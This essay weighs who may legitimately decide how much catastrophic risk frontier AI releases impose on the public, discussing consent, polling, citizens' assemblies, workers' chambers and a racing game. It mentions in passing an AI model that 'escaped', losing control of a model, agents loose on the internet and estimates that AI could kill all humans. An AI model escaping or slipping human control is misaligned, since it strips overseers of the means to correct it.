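Inspectors can tell a government whether a rival is cheating, and evaluators can tell a board what a model can do, but neither can say how much danger other people should have to live with. Suppose a new model would lead to medicines that save 2,000 lives but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so on average releasing the model saves more lives than it takes. But most of the people killed in the epidemic would not be the patients who needed the medicines, and a virologist has no special skill in judging whether that is fair.

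Companies already make such judgements, often in technical language. OpenAI asked whether Astra's safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, but no test result can show how much is sufficient. Altman has been more direct, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency (quoted in Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

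### The argument from consent

Spelled out, Austin's reply has three premises:

1. Developing or releasing a frontier model can impose a serious risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. A decision to impose such a risk needs an authority that those people can accept or remove.
3. Company directors do not have that authority.

If all three are true, directors should not have the final say over how much risk the public bears. They could still refuse to release a model that the public would accept.

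Some evidence for the first premise comes from the companies' own staff. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. That is a personal guess, but the premise holds at much lower odds, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to about 8 million expected deaths.

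Defenders of fast development can reply that delay also harms people without their consent, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have found. This is a good reason not to assume that delay is safe, but it doesn't support the directors' claim to decide, because whoever makes either choice needs the authority to do so.

The second premise is too strong if it means that every affected person must agree, since one objector could then stop any airport or power station. It is more plausible if it requires only collective authority, under which a minority may dislike a decision but can try to change it.

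Companies in other industries also lawfully impose risks on people without asking them, but carmakers are a weak precedent for frontier AI developers. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill pedestrians, but it works within crash standards, speed limits and liability rules that legislatures set and can tighten, so pedestrians have had some say. American and European law mostly lacks equivalent limits for frontier models. The comparison is weakest for a catastrophe too large for victims to be compensated.

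As for the third premise, the boards of the frontier companies are chosen by trustees, founders, stockholders or fellow directors. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's Foundation, which is the closest thing to public authority over any of these boards, but the two states have only about 0.5% of the world's population.

### Do elected governments already supply the authority?

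Legislatures can change the rules at any time, so they have arguably authorised boards to decide by leaving the decision with them. American voters also had a chance to object in November 2026. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, but Wiblin ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash.

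Congress's silence gives boards only weak authority, though, because it has never voted to let them decide how much risk to take. The Senate's nine forums on AI in 2023 were held behind closed doors, so the public could hardly have known what it was accepting. Some members of Congress now want to act, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But even after their gains, the Democrats are well short of the votes needed to override a presidential veto.

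Foreigners cannot vote for Congress. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the citizens' movement Eumans objects to AI being developed on terms set "almost entirely by a handful of companies and two governments".

An American law that limited the risk a company may impose would largely answer the consent argument for Americans, because directors would choose within limits that voters could change. It would answer it less fully for everyone else, because they can't vote in American elections.

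### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans clearly want more caution, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63% in favour | Austin, from the Wall Street Journal |
| Immediate federal regulation | 57% in favour | Austin, from the Wall Street Journal |
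| Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favour | Austin, from Quinnipiac University |
| Keeping government safety rules even if development slows | About 80% in favour | Wiblin |
| The speed of AI's progress | 67% too quick, 2% too slow | Wiblin |

Austin wrote in October and Wiblin after the elections. Neither gives the samples, field dates or full questions alongside these figures, so differences of a few points mean little. The fourth question resembles one Gallup put to about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, when 80 per cent also preferred safety rules to faster development.

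The question about a pause combines two subjects, so somebody who dislikes a data centre near their home could say yes without any opinion on training runs. It also gives the purpose of a pause but none of the possible drawbacks. The Quinnipiac question does include a possible drawback, slower development, but it asks about standards rather than a pause. None of the questions, as reported, mentions China. A pollster could ask half the sample to assume that Chinese companies would carry on, and measure how far support for a pause falls. For now, the polls are better evidence of public support for stricter rules than for a halt.

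Polls offer less guidance on who should set the pace. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set guardrails for AI. Democrats and independents were especially distrustful of the government, which Republicans then controlled. This complicates the consent argument, because many people would apparently rather leave the decision to unelected experts. But people who answer polls have seldom heard both sides, and *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls give only broad indications of what the public thinks of different proposals.

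### Landemore's global assembly

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think about an issue if they had time to learn about it. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the selection to match the population by age, sex, education and region. The members hear witnesses, discuss the subject in small groups and vote on recommendations.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, calls for a global assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The essay compares the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each will leave to catch a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. Hunters who trust each other to stay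 don't need anyone to punish deserters.

The two-company race in which a catastrophe hurts both sides has this structure. If *q* is the probability that company B holds back, company A can expect 3*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) from holding back and 2.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better when *q* is above two-thirds. A witness whom both sides trusted could therefore end the race by raising each side's confidence that the other will hold back from, say, a half to three-quarters. Reassurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

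The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would provide some of the facts. Landemore and Tang argue that these evaluators can't reassure a rival government on their own, because the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds. An independent assembly could write the thresholds instead. But its members couldn't watch a training run themselves, so reassuring a rival government would still depend on inspectors having access to the data centres.

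People would also argue over how to select members. A world assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans, although most frontier AI developers are American.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, describes how a global process could work and what force its verdict would have. She had earlier proposed assemblies without such a hurry, in Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. She now fears there may be too little time and suggests three tiers:

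1. Within months, chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would ask people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The UN would convene it.

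The result would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, without a court to enforce it. Landemore expects that countries defying it would lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favourable terms for buying chips. She admits that many signatories of the Universal Declaration violate it daily. The penalties would also need the cooperation of the countries that control the chips, above all the United States, which would be unlikely to penalise itself.

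*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller plan with more leverage over companies. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would train for three months and then select three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of them. This could work without a treaty, but it would not control how fast models' abilities grow.

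### What past assemblies changed

Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to propose constitutional changes, leaving the decision to the whole electorate. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended replacing the country's constitutional near-ban on abortion. The government called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the ban in 2018. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly's work, after the government had changed some of the wording.

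France's climate convention had 150 members, who made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three and his government weakened others. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

Assemblies that have discussed AI have had less effect so far. In November 2026 about 150 people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, with AI among the topics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission promised only that the proposals would inform its work. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that favours government by lottery, cites ten such European panels, with around 2,000 members, as proof that citizens can deliberate across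 the EU, but this doesn't show that officials act on the panels' recommendations. The 40 members of a 2025 assembly on AI made 20 proposals and wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", according to the assembly's report, which is on the website of the Swiss university EPFL.

An assembly of 40 people is small for deciding a close question. If 60 per cent of a population oppose a risk, a purely random group of 40 will fail to have a majority against it about 13 per cent of the time. The failure rate falls to about 3 per cent with 100 members and about 1 per cent with 150. Real assemblies are less reliable, because many people decline the invitation and those who accept may think differently from those who decline.

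A global assembly could build on work already under way. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent assembly that was then forming, with climate as its first subject. In July 2026, a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI sent recommendations to the UN's Global Dialogue for giving citizens a part in its next meeting.

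### The companies' own trials

AI companies have asked the public for advice several times. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, reports these numbers:

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022, on harassment in virtual reality | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Showed that online deliberation works at this scale |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024, on generative AI | More than 1,000 people each time | Views on matters such as chatbots' openness and data retention |
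| Anthropic, 2023, on principles for a model | About 1,000 Americans | A test model that was less biased in some areas |
| OpenAI, 2023, on ways to gather opinions | 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototypes that OpenAI never used at full scale |
| Anthropic, 2025, on hopes for AI | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | Interviews about how people use Claude and want to use it |

Anthropic's 2023 trial is the most encouraging because the public's principles went into a working model and improved some of its answers. But a small internal team, with input from outside experts and Claude, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for the model in January 2026. Landemore does not credit any of the trials with changing a company's decision on whether to train or release a frontier model.

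Governments may have made more use of such exercises. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on Anthropic's 2023 trial, also runs surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* says that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa have used the findings in advisory reports and in planning what to buy, though this is the organisation's own account.

### A chamber for workers

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Ferreras (2025) would give more power to the people who build the models. She argues that regulators will always know less than the industry, and will therefore either stifle useful work or let companies shape the rules. She would keep the shareholders' board and add a second chamber that represents employees. The two chambers would choose the top executives together, and each could veto major strategic decisions.

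Large German companies already give workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board. Shareholders can still win a tie because they choose the chair, who has the deciding vote, but they could not do so under Ferreras's plan.

A workers' chamber could bring warnings to people with power much sooner. Some OpenAI staff saw agents on the internet in May, and an elected representative with a veto might have stopped the tests. But when OpenAI's employees overruled the board in November 2023, many of them were waiting to sell shares, and a chamber they elected would have similar financial interests. A few thousand employees also cannot consent to a risk on behalf of everybody else. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* makes the same objection to leaving these choices to owners, workers, experts or politicians alone.

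### Competence, speed and manipulation

Critics of assemblies doubt that randomly chosen people can understand frontier AI. Members would have to understand what the experts disagree about and how uncertain the estimates are, but they would not have to interpret a virology test. Several months of preparation should be enough if the briefings are fair. Under Frazier's plan, experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, so the industry could influence members before they voted.

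The slowness of assemblies is harder to fix. France's convention took about nine months and the European panel three. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after concluding that it might have reached a Critical level of hacking ability, so an assembly started that day would have finished long after the release. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that members agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. That would work for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

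A lottery makes it difficult to bribe members before they are chosen, but companies could lobby them afterwards, and an authoritarian government could threaten its citizens. Organisers can also steer an assembly by choosing the questions and the witnesses. Landemore's first tier adds another risk, because AI companies' own models would summarise what people said. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and less varied than humanity's. Having several models check one another might help, but a few companies would still control all of them. Giving the same question to two assemblies with different organisers would be a better check. If their answers differed widely, neither would deserve much weight.

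The consent argument also counts against assemblies, because the public doesn't elect their members and can't vote them out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to such temporary bodies and more to the lasting publics on which democracy depends. An assembly can gain authority from a legislature that agrees beforehand to vote on its proposals, or from a referendum, as in Ireland. This would be much harder for a global assembly than a national one, because no world legislature or referendum exists.

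### What an assembly could decide

Xiyue separates the tasks that suit an assembly from those that don't. Applied to frontier AI, the division looks like this:

| Choice | Could an assembly make it? |
|---|---|
| How much risk of catastrophe to accept, and for what benefits | Yes |
| Whether AI should advance more slowly over the next few years | Yes, with expert advice on the consequences |
| What officials may do in an emergency | Yes, if it meets beforehand |
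| Whether a company or regulator kept to the agreed limits | Yes, afterwards, once investigators have established the facts |
| Whether a model has a dangerous ability, or why it escaped | No, this needs specialists and often secret information |
| Whether to switch a model off tonight | No |

Assemblies are therefore better suited to decisions about pace than to most decisions about safety. A country can spend six months choosing a limit on the growth of training runs, but someone has to judge a finished model within weeks.

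Specialists would still have to turn the assembly's verdict into rules. Members might decide that no company should take more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control of a model, but no existing test can measure a chance that small. A regulator would have to choose tests and safeguards that seemed strict enough, publish its reasons, and let a later assembly judge whether it had respected the limit.
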